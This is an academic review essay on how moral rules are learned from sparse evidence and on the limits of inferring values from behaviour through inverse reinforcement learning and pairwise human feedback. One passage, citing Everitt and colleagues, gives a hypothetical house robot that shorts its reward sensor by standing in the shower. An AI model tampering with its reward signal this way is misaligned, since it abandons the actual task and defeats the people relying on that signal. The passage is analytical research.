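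Nichols says much the same about intended and foreseen harm. Making a classmate cry to create a diversion breaks both a narrow rule against intending such distress and a wider rule against knowingly causing it. Making her cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm breaks only the wider rule. If this is right, a child can begin to learn double effect without hearing an adult excuse a side effect, provided the rebukes she hears are nearly all for intended harm. This condition is doubtful, since parents also scold children for making noise when the children know the baby is asleep. The narrow rule is also not the full doctrine, which permits a harmful side effect only if the good effect is weighty enough.

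Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain how children could infer rules narrower than utilitarian ones from limited and ambiguous evidence. In their experiments, participants who saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, inferred an act-based rule, one that forbids causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone doesn't easily explain such a quick conclusion, since one rebuke in the nursery example would make the narrow rule only 71 per cent likely. The participants probably expected an act-based rule from the start.

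### Expecting the next rule to be like the last

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn to expect act-based rules, though this expectation could also be innate. They would learn it by forming what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a generalisation about other generalisations. Suppose you draw marbles from several bags and find that each bag contains only one colour. If you then draw a single blue marble from a new bag, you will expect the rest to be blue, even if you have never seen a bag of blue marbles. In the same way, a child who has learned many act-based rules may expect the next rule to be act-based.

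Laplace's rule of succession shows how strong such an expectation can become. If a child begins with no idea how common act-based rules are, and the first nine she learns are all act-based, the probability that the next one will be is (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), which gives odds of 10 to 1. One rebuke for knocking down a tower then raises the odds to 25 to 1, so with the prior she formed from earlier rules, a single example is enough.

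This account works only if most of the rules that children learn early are act-based and children can learn the first few without the overhypothesis. It is also hard to test on adults, because they already know so many rules that a learned bias and an innate one would look alike. People raised mostly on rules against allowing things would be more informative. If the bias is learned, they should expect the next rule to be against allowing something too, whereas with a fixed innate bias they would still expect an act-based rule. An innate bias that experience can change would be harder to rule out.

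### Whom does a rule apply to?

Rules also differ in whom they cover. An anthropologist reported in 1972 that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Psychologists often attribute such parochial rules to a tribal bias. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested whether people might instead infer them from evidence.

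The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore ribbons. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers from the same group, each labelled "This is against the rule". The researchers asked whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule, and varied the first group's share of the population. If that group made up a fifth of the population, four random violators of a general ribbon ban would all come from it only once in 625 times. If it made up four fifths, this would happen about 41 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a parochial rule would be weak.

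The table compares people's answers with those of a Bayesian model that initially gives a parochial rule and an inclusive rule equal probability. It lists how often people extended the rule to the other group and the probability the model assigned to the rule applying there.

| Rule-breakers' group, share of islanders | Unbiased model | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
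| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | Not tested |

Adults responded to group size in the direction the size principle predicts. In a separate experiment with 120 children, responses differed by age. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in 24 per cent of usable trials when the rule-breakers came from a small minority, compared with 55 per cent when they came from a large majority. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62 and 58 per cent, so group size made little difference to their judgements. Group size had some effect when the researchers asked children to state the rule in their own words.

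Both adults and children applied rules more broadly than the model did. Partington and colleagues explain that some bias of this kind is unavoidable because the size principle always favours the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. Without such a bias, a learner who considered every possible rule would only memorise her examples, as in Mitchell's argument. They suggest that people may have an overhypothesis that rules apply broadly unless they learn otherwise.

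An inclusive prior cannot be the whole explanation, however. If we treat the adults' answers as degrees of confidence, their prior odds in favour of an inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1 when the minority was small, but only about 2 to 1 when the majority was large. People seem to have given the four examples less weight than they carry in the model. The model assumes that the violations are a random, independent sample, and *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020), an earlier report of the adult experiment, states this assumption. Participants may have doubted it, and some may have guessed, since about one in ten did not apply the rule even to another member of the rule-breakers' own group.

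These results leave open whether people have a tribal bias, but they affect how researchers should look for one. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare children's answers with chance. A child who has only seen Glerks break a rule has some reason to think the rule applies only to Glerks, and isn't prejudiced for leaning that way. Their meta-analysis of 1,369 children suggested that children's answers were appropriately sensitive to the evidence.

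Rules about ribbons and hats are not moral rules, though, and children may start with different expectations about moral ones. The 2023 paper cites earlier work suggesting that children treat moral norms as inclusive and conventional norms as parochial. If they did so even when the evidence for both kinds of norm was the same, that would suggest a specifically moral prior.

### Filling the gaps

No list of rules covers everything a person might do, but learners can fill the gaps with a closure principle, a default for cases the rules do not mention. The default can be natural liberty, which permits whatever the rules do not forbid, or residual prohibition, which forbids whatever they do not permit. Mikhail makes closure part of his innate moral grammar, but Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules*, propose that people can infer which default applies. A knowledgeable, efficient teacher will list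 either what people may do or what they may not, whichever list is shorter. A list of prohibitions therefore suggests that most other things are permitted.

Mikhail and Nichols later studied this together, with children as well as adults. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 120 adults about a farm whose *Rules of Mice* contained only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. The adults then rated on a six-point scale whether a mouse called Marky was permitted, forbidden or obliged to visit the green barn. The researchers told 103 children aged four to six a simpler version and asked whether it was okay for Marky to go in and whether he had to.

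| Rule for the red and yellow barns | Adults: permitted | Adults: forbidden | Adults: obligatory | Children who said "okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 10 of 33 |

Adults switched defaults according to the rules they had read. Children showed a similar but weaker pattern, and among those who heard prohibitions, the older ones were more likely to say the green barn was okay. When the rules stated obligations, adults leaned towards thinking Marky could visit the green barn once he had done his duty, but most children thought he could not. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may tend to enforce norms strictly or confuse what people ought to do with what they can do. They also point out that American adults may value free choice more than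 adults elsewhere.

The adults had an easier task than most moral learners because the story told them that there were only two rules, whereas a parent never gives a child all the rules. Still, the experiment shows that adults can choose a default based on how someone states the rules, so they do not need the same closure principle for every system of rules.

### What the learner has to know already

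All these calculations begin with a short list of possible rules about acts, outcomes, intentions and groups. Susan Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, complains that research on category learning does not try to explain where the features in its models come from. The British empiricists did try, by building concepts out of perceptions, but she thinks they were bound to fail because nobody can express the meaning of words such as "cause" and "good" in perceptual terms. Nichols (2017), in *The essence of mentalistic agents*, makes a start on one of the unexplained concepts by describing what he calls "rudimentary" ways in which learning theory can shed light on the concept of an agent with a mind.

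Wherever they come from, most of these concepts are no more specific to morality than the ones Mikhail's trees require. A child also needs the idea of a group to understand why some people speak another language. Even the distinction between doing and allowing applies outside morality, as in the difference between opening a window and leaving it open.

The learner also has to ignore, or give little weight to, a huge number of possible rules. Adults can only rebuke a child for acts they find out about, so "don't take cookies if someone will catch you" fits every rebuke she has received for taking cookies, and it covers fewer acts than "don't take cookies". A child who applied the size principle mechanically would conclude that there is nothing wrong with secret theft. She can avoid this mistake by realising that adults would not rebuke unseen thefts under either rule. This requires her to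 understand what other people know, but not to make any moral assumption. The same reasoning weakens Nichols's explanation of doing and allowing. Adults notice a shove more easily than a failure to help, so a child who rarely hears rebukes for failing to help should not be too sure that it is allowed.

The size principle therefore depends on how examples reach the learner. If a teacher picked acts at random from everything people do and then labelled them, the chance of picking any given act would be the same under every rule, so the narrower rule would gain no advantage. Closure principles depend on the further assumption that the teacher is trying to be informative. Both assumptions are about communication and teaching in general, and children make similar ones when they learn the word "Dalmatian".

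Recognising a rebuke as evidence of a rule may be more demanding. The experimenters told participants that there were rules and which acts broke them, but a child who hears "No!" has to work out whether her father is stating a rule, losing his temper or warning her about the stove. Without some idea that rules apply to people in general, she would learn only that her father dislikes what she is doing now. Children seem ready to find such rules. Stegall and colleagues cite a study in which three-year-olds inferred an unstated norm from a single action. This readiness could well be innate, but it applies to games and table manners as well as morality. Lopez, who helped develop the statistical account, accepts that children probably have innate social and normative capacities and denies only that these must be specifically moral.

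The learner still needs to distinguish what is wrong from what is merely against the rules. Nichols proposes that people use agreement as evidence of whether a claim is universally true. An Australian child may assume that July is a winter month everywhere until she notices that people in films call it a summer month, and then conclude that the season depends on where you live. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people also use consensus to judge whether moral claims are universally true. This could explain part of the distinction between morality and convention that Dwyer thought children could not learn. But agreement isn't enough to make a rule moral, since everyone agrees that you shouldn't eat soup with a fork and nobody thinks doing so is immoral.

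### Forgotten birthdays and changed minds

May objects that many ordinary duties are wider than Nichols's examples suggest. People often wrong each other through omissions and foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can reply that the size principle favours a narrow rule only until the learner meets evidence for a wider one, and May agrees that the theory allows this. For example, a child whose parents scold her for leaving dishes unwashed will learn that doing so is wrong.

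This reply saves the size principle but makes the overhypothesis harder to defend. If duties of this kind are common, children have less reason to expect that the next rule will be act-based. Perhaps they learn enough rules about hitting and grabbing to form that expectation before anyone expects them to remember a birthday, but checking this would require counting the rules they learn. It is also unclear how people extend duties to new cases. In the experiment with the mice, neither adults nor children inferred a new obligation from any of the rules, yet Stegall and colleagues cite evidence that young children think people must help even strangers.

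May's other objection concerns moral change. In Nichols's theory, a learner's evidence is mainly what other people treat as violations, so a perfectly rational Mbuti child would conclude that stealing from villagers is fine. Partington and colleagues call this a "garbage in, garbage out" problem and suggest giving learners evidence that supports more inclusive norms. Nichols also says that different evidence could move people towards more inclusive moralities.

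But someone has to see that the existing rules are wrong before anyone can supply better evidence. May's example is the rapid change in how Americans regard gay people. Attitudes shifted across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so the cause was not simply a new generation learning rules that differed from its parents'. He thinks a larger cause was that people discovered that relatives and friends they already loved were gay, and could not consistently respect those relationships while condemning similar ones. *Resource-rational contractualism* offers another explanation, that people revise and override rules by looking for arrangements that would benefit everyone involved, and use rules as shortcuts. On either view, people do more than infer which rules their community already has. This is evidence against the idea that statistical inference explains all moral learning,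 but it is not evidence for innate moral rules, because people also notice inconsistencies and look for mutually beneficial deals when no moral question is at stake.

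## Can values be inferred from the behaviour of a rational agent?

An observer who wants to know what someone values usually has no labelled examples, only the person's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. This is useful because some goals are easier to demonstrate than to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. They explain that economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and that both fields assume people choose rationally.

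That assumption makes the observer's task much easier, but even with unlimited data she can recover only part of what a person values. Researchers call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer.

### One evening, three explanations

The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability τ(s′|s,a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on gets a total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and its policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. The observer knows the policy and every part of the process except the reward function.

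Suppose Martin can spend the evening watching television or helping his neighbour move furniture, after which she always cooks him dinner. He always helps. Television is worth 1 to him, and γ is 0.5, so a reward one step later counts half as much. Here are three reward functions that would explain his behaviour.

| What Martin values | Reward for helping | Next step, with dinner | Next step, without dinner |
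|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Having helped | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Dinner | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In each case helping has a total of 4, either 4 at once or half of 8, which is higher than the total for television. The observer can't tell whether Martin is kind, enjoys the feeling of having done a good deed, or is just hungry.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used the term degeneracy to mean that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. These always include a constant reward function, such as zero for everything. If Martin cared about nothing, every policy would be optimal for him, including always helping.

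Ng and Russell also worked out which reward functions belong to the set. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, while P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action *a*. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The inequality means that the agent never gains by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy, which is always true when R = 0.

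Ng and Russell suggested choosing the solution under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is an inductive prior, since nothing in the behaviour favours that reward function over the other solutions.

### Changing the reward but not the behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what an optimal agent does. If Martin's rewards doubled, helping would be worth 8 and television 2, instead of 4 and 1, and he would still help.

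Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if the process goes on forever. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that it may not be when some courses of action take longer than others. Helping takes Martin two steps and television takes one. Subtracting 10 from the reward at each step would bring helping to a total of −11 and television to −9, so he would watch television.

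Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the process, and define a new reward function

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the agent's total. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁), and so on until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so its total changes by the same amount whatever it does.

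Martin's "having helped" reward function comes from "helping" in this way, with Φ equal to −8 once he has helped and 0 otherwise. The reward for helping becomes 4 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0, and the reward for the next step becomes 0 − (−8) = 8. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from positive rescaling and similar changes, it is the only change guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal if we know nothing else about the process.

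### When the world changes

Now suppose the neighbour stops cooking dinner, or she still cooks but Martin becomes so impatient that γ falls to 0.1. The table shows the total value of helping for him, compared with 1 for television.

| What Martin values | Usual evening | No dinner | Dinner, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 4: helps | 4: helps | 4: helps |
| Having helped | 4: helps | 4: helps | 0.8: watches television |
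| Dinner | 4: helps | 0: watches television | 0.8: watches television |

"Helping" and "having helped" lead to the same behaviour whatever the neighbour does, because they differ only by potential shaping. They lead to different behaviour when γ changes, because the extra terms cancelled only for γ = 0.5. "Dinner" differs from "having helped" only in the reward for going without dinner after helping. That had never happened, so the earlier evenings contained no evidence about that reward. Together, the two changes would reveal which of the three reward functions is Martin's.

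Anyone deciding whether to rely on Martin needs to know what he would do without the dinner. Economists have a similar interest in people's reasons. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used Danish drivers' behaviour under one of the world's highest car taxes to estimate what they want, then used the estimates to predict how they would respond to lower taxes.

### What experiments can settle

Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only how we write a reward function down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Experimental ambiguity arises when the agent has not faced a choice that reveals what it prefers. For example, an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to square *x* may care only about *x*, or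 it may also like square *y* and pass through it when that doesn't make the path longer. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* only four.

Amin and Singh applied the widest-margin rule to behaviour in 100 simulated mazes, one at a time and with various settings. Each maze had 100 squares, of which one was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even with the best combination of settings, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than 5 per maze.

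An experimenter who could redesign the agent's world would need few experiments to infer its values. She would first arrange the states in pairs and let the agent stay in one state or move to the other, which would halve the number of candidates for the best state each time. She would find the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, she would offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until it was indifferent. Because she can test all the states at once, 1,000 states would take about ten experiments to find the best, ten to find the worst, and seven to place the rest to within a hundredth of the range between them.

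An agent that cares about nothing might do anything, so no experiment could rule out that the agent is like this. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only with agents that care about something. They also accept that nobody has this much control over an agent's environment. For a person, the gambles would have to include a real chance of the worst thing that could happen to them.

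### Learning from two environments

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that two environments can be enough if the agent's choices are somewhat random. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is roughly the total reward it can expect after that action and λ is a known number that measures how random its choices are. With λ = 1, Martin would help on about 95 per cent of evenings, because helping is worth 3 more than television. If his rewards doubled, he would help on 99.8 per cent. An observer could therefore infer the scale of his rewards from how often he helps, which would be impossible if he always chose the better option.

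A single environment still leaves a lot open. Cao and colleagues proved that if we pick any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) v(s′)

leads to exactly the observed policy π. The terms in *v* are potential shaping again. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state.

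A second environment, with a different discount factor or different transition probabilities, supplies more equations. If the two environments differ in the right way, the policies determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can shape the reward into the same new function, because the observer then cannot tell the old and new functions apart. In Martin's case, changing γ from 0.5 to 0.1 distinguishes "helping" from "having helped". If he values helping, he will still help on 95 per cent of evenings, but if he values having helped, the figure will fall to 45 per cent.

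Cao and colleagues note that if the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. The values must also be the same in both environments. Martin may never become more impatient, so an observer might compare him with a more impatient man instead. But then she has to assume that the two men value the same things, which is close to what she was trying to find out.

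Later work has found that the ambiguity persists. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about single environments to much more general states and actions, and again finds that behaviour does not determine potential shaping or the rewards in situations that never occur. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers agents that respond to each other. One pair of policies may not determine the exact reward function, so the goal is only to find one that approximately preserves how the players respond.

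Researchers who have data from only one environment often add an assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two standard ones, called normalisations, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the approach of fixing the reward of an "anchor" action in advance. The choice of normalisation can change which values we infer, not just the units we measure them in. We conclude that Martin values helping if we fix the reward for the step after helping at zero, but that he values having helped if we fix the reward for helping itself at zero. This choice is a normative assumption, meaning one about what people value or how rational they are that their behaviour alone cannot establish.

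### Which data reveal the most

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare kinds of data by asking which reward functions would produce the same data, no matter how much is collected. The table lists four kinds, from most to least informative, and each row also leaves undetermined whatever the rows above it do. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions.

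| Data | What else remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach; potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state |
| Behaviour of a noisily rational agent | All potential shaping; how an action's reward depends on its result |
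| Behaviour of a perfectly rational agent | Any other change that keeps the best actions best |

The behaviour of a noisily rational agent reveals only the average reward for each action. If Martin's neighbour thanked him half the time, Martin would behave the same way whether helping was worth 4 to him with or without thanks, or 8 when he was thanked and 0 when he wasn't.

Noise is useful in comparisons too. People who always choose the better of two trajectories reveal only which one they prefer. If they make more mistakes when the trajectories are closer in value, the frequency of their mistakes also reveals the size of the difference in value, but only if the observer knows exactly how that frequency depends on the difference.

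Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data recommends the same actions. In an unchanged environment, almost all the kinds of data Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find an optimal policy. The exception is comparisons without noise. Knowing that someone prefers a holiday to a quiet weekend, and a quiet weekend to a stay in hospital, does not tell us whether she would risk hospital for the holiday. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer which routes travellers prefer, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. For recommending routes, it hardly matters whether drivers enjoy the scenic road or the feeling of having taken it.

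In a new environment, the same ambiguity can make a learned reward function useless. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment but assign any expected rewards at all to actions whose effects have changed. This result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome, as they do if Martin wants dinner. Cao and colleagues restrict the hypothesis space by letting rewards depend only on the state and the action. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls partial identifiability the main obstacle to using learned rewards for many purposes, and proposes a method that takes the remaining ambiguity into account.

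### Asking people to compare

Developers of language models often learn what people want by asking them to choose the better of two answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer an answer with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that such choices can reveal only differences between rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that the comparisons have to connect all the items. If people compared lies with lies and thefts with thefts, but never a lie with a theft, no amount of data would show whether they thought a particular lie was worse than a particular theft.

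The Bradley–Terry model also assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if the noise varies between answers, comparisons alone cannot determine both the average reward of an answer and how much opinions of it vary. Asking how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed standards solves this problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices also cannot show whether the values of different options tend to rise and fall together. Learning this requires choices among three options.

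Uneven attention causes a more serious problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People easily see why B is better than C but struggle to see why A is better than either. In one version, they choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent. The majority is right about every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry model that best fits these votes ranks B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin.

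Xing proves that votes between options, however many we collect, cannot separate what people value from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default, such as an answer in a familiar format. If we can assume any defaults, any rewards will fit any votes. Other measurements, such as response times, may help. In a visual task with known right answers, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most, so response times contained information about the size of the difference that the choices did not.

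Xing also analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. A single score for each model left 4.2 per cent of the variation in the results unexplained, while chance alone would leave about 2.5 per cent on average. The difference is statistically significant but small. It could come from uneven attention, or from combining votes from people with different tastes or on different kinds of question.

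### The rule the observer has to know

All the positive results assume that the observer knows the agent's planner, which is the procedure that turns its reward function into its policy, whether rationally or not. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always chooses optimally. Cao and colleagues assume that it chooses with a known degree of randomness, and a similar assumption about people who compare answers underlies the Bradley–Terry model. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking applies only if the data come from the process the learner assumes, and that people are rarely optimal or noisily rational in exactly the standard way.

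Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, psychology and artificial intelligence. Any model simple enough to use will therefore be partly wrong, and how much this matters depends on the error. Even to infer the scale of Martin's rewards, the observer must know λ, since doubling both the rewards and λ leaves his behaviour unchanged. Unless the observer assumes that Martin tends to choose what he values more, they cannot rule out that he loves television and is very bad at getting what he wants.

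## Why does a preference for simple explanations fail when the agent may be irrational?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that once an observer allows that people may be irrational, some of the simplest explanations of their behaviour are absurd, and the sensible explanation is probably not among the simplest. A learner that favours simple hypotheses therefore may not reject the far-fetched idea that Martin loves television but is very bad at getting what he wants, even though this sounds more complicated than saying that he prefers to help.

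### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, and a planner *p*, which represents all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Amin and Singh's experimenter could learn about an agent by redesigning its world, but this observer can already predict the result of every such experiment, so she would learn nothing new by watching the person longer.

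Even so, she can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose Nora eats in a canteen that offers cake and salad, and she always takes the cake. She may be rational and prefer cake. Armstrong and Mindermann represent this explanation with a greedy planner, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function, R_π, which gives 1 to the action her policy, π, chooses and 0 to every other action.

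She may also be an anti-rational cake-hater. The negative of a planner, −p, reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would have done, so −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g therefore takes the action with the lowest reward. If we give it the reward function −R_π, it also chooses cake, because

−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

Finally, Nora may have no preferences and act only from habit. Her reward function is then zero everywhere, and her planner is p_π from the proof, which ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate. Anyone could construct them from any policy without knowing anything about people.

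Now suppose a friend is making Nora's lunch and wants to give her what she values. The table shows how much Nora loses, compared with the better dish, if the friend serves cake or salad.

| Explanation | Pair | Value of cake | Value of salad | Loss from cake | Loss from salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
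| Creature of habit | (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either dish could give Nora a loss of 1. If the friend chooses by tossing a coin, the expected loss is 0.5 whether Nora loves or hates cake, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

### Half of the worst possible loss

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version of this result, for agents that receive false rewards. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. The robot may be achieving nothing if it stays in the shower, but if it bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is false and the reward for showering is real.

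The regret of a policy is the difference between the total reward it can expect and the total that the best policy could expect. Everitt and colleagues proved that if any reward function and any distortion are possible, every policy π has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R).

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror image, each true reward *r* becomes 1 − r, and the sensor's distortion changes to match, so the robot observes the same thing in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it earns a total of G over *n* steps in the original world, it earns n − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The robot's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible total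 is n − m, so its regret is (n − m) − (n − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the world in which M − m is largest gives the bound.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, thought adapting the theorem had taken little work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar result, in which an agent that doesn't know which of two states is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

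The theorem's bound applies to the worst case. If Nora's friend thought there was a 99 per cent chance that Nora loved cake and a 1 per cent chance that she hated it, serving cake would have an expected loss of only 0.01. So the friend needs a reason to think one explanation more probable than another, and simplicity is the obvious candidate. Preferring simple explanations is also the usual way around no-free-lunch theorems like Wolpert's.

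### Why the absurd explanations are simple

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of an object's shortest program in a given programming language. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit.

Whatever the simplest pair that fits Nora's policy is, a program for that pair becomes a program for her policy with one short added instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn this into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The creature of habit needs a planner that ignores its input and a reward of zero. The cake-lover needs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that searches for the highest reward, which takes a loop and a comparison. The cake-hater needs the same instructions as the cake-lover, plus two minus signs.

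Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if such conversions never add more than *c* bits. They proved that in such a language, each degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. If the simplest pair took a million bits and *c* were 300, no degenerate pair would take more than 1,000,300. They did not prove that *c* is small for ordinary programming languages, but this is hard to doubt because the conversions are so short.

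The same reasoning applies to the sensible explanation. If (p, R) fits the policy, then so does (−p, −R), and their complexities differ by at most c because adding two minus signs turns either pair into the other. Suppose the sensible explanation of Nora's behavior is that she values her health and usually looks after it, but gives in to temptation at lunch. In the opposite explanation, she wants to ruin her health but usually fails, because she keeps going for walks and visiting the dentist, and she acts on what she wants only at lunch. A friend who believed this would try to help her by discouraging her walks.

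### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, though their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has managed to formalise. They point out that a formal definition would probably solve the original problem.

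One argument is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of information about people's biases. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out how much someone values chocolate, we have to separate the effect of the number from the effect of their tastes, for each product and each person. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, because the cake-lover and the creature of habit never make a mistake and the cake-hater makes the same mistake every time.

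All this information might still follow from the policy in some simple way. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt it because people who agree about what someone did can disagree about whether it was rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds when a researcher argued for one of the answers. People even assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. If they are right, any account of where Nora goes wrong depends partly on who gives it, and her policy does not contain that information.

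Their last argument is that philosophers and scientists have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it assumes that people choose rationally. Taken literally, it implies that anyone who fails to reach a goal they could have reached did not want it.

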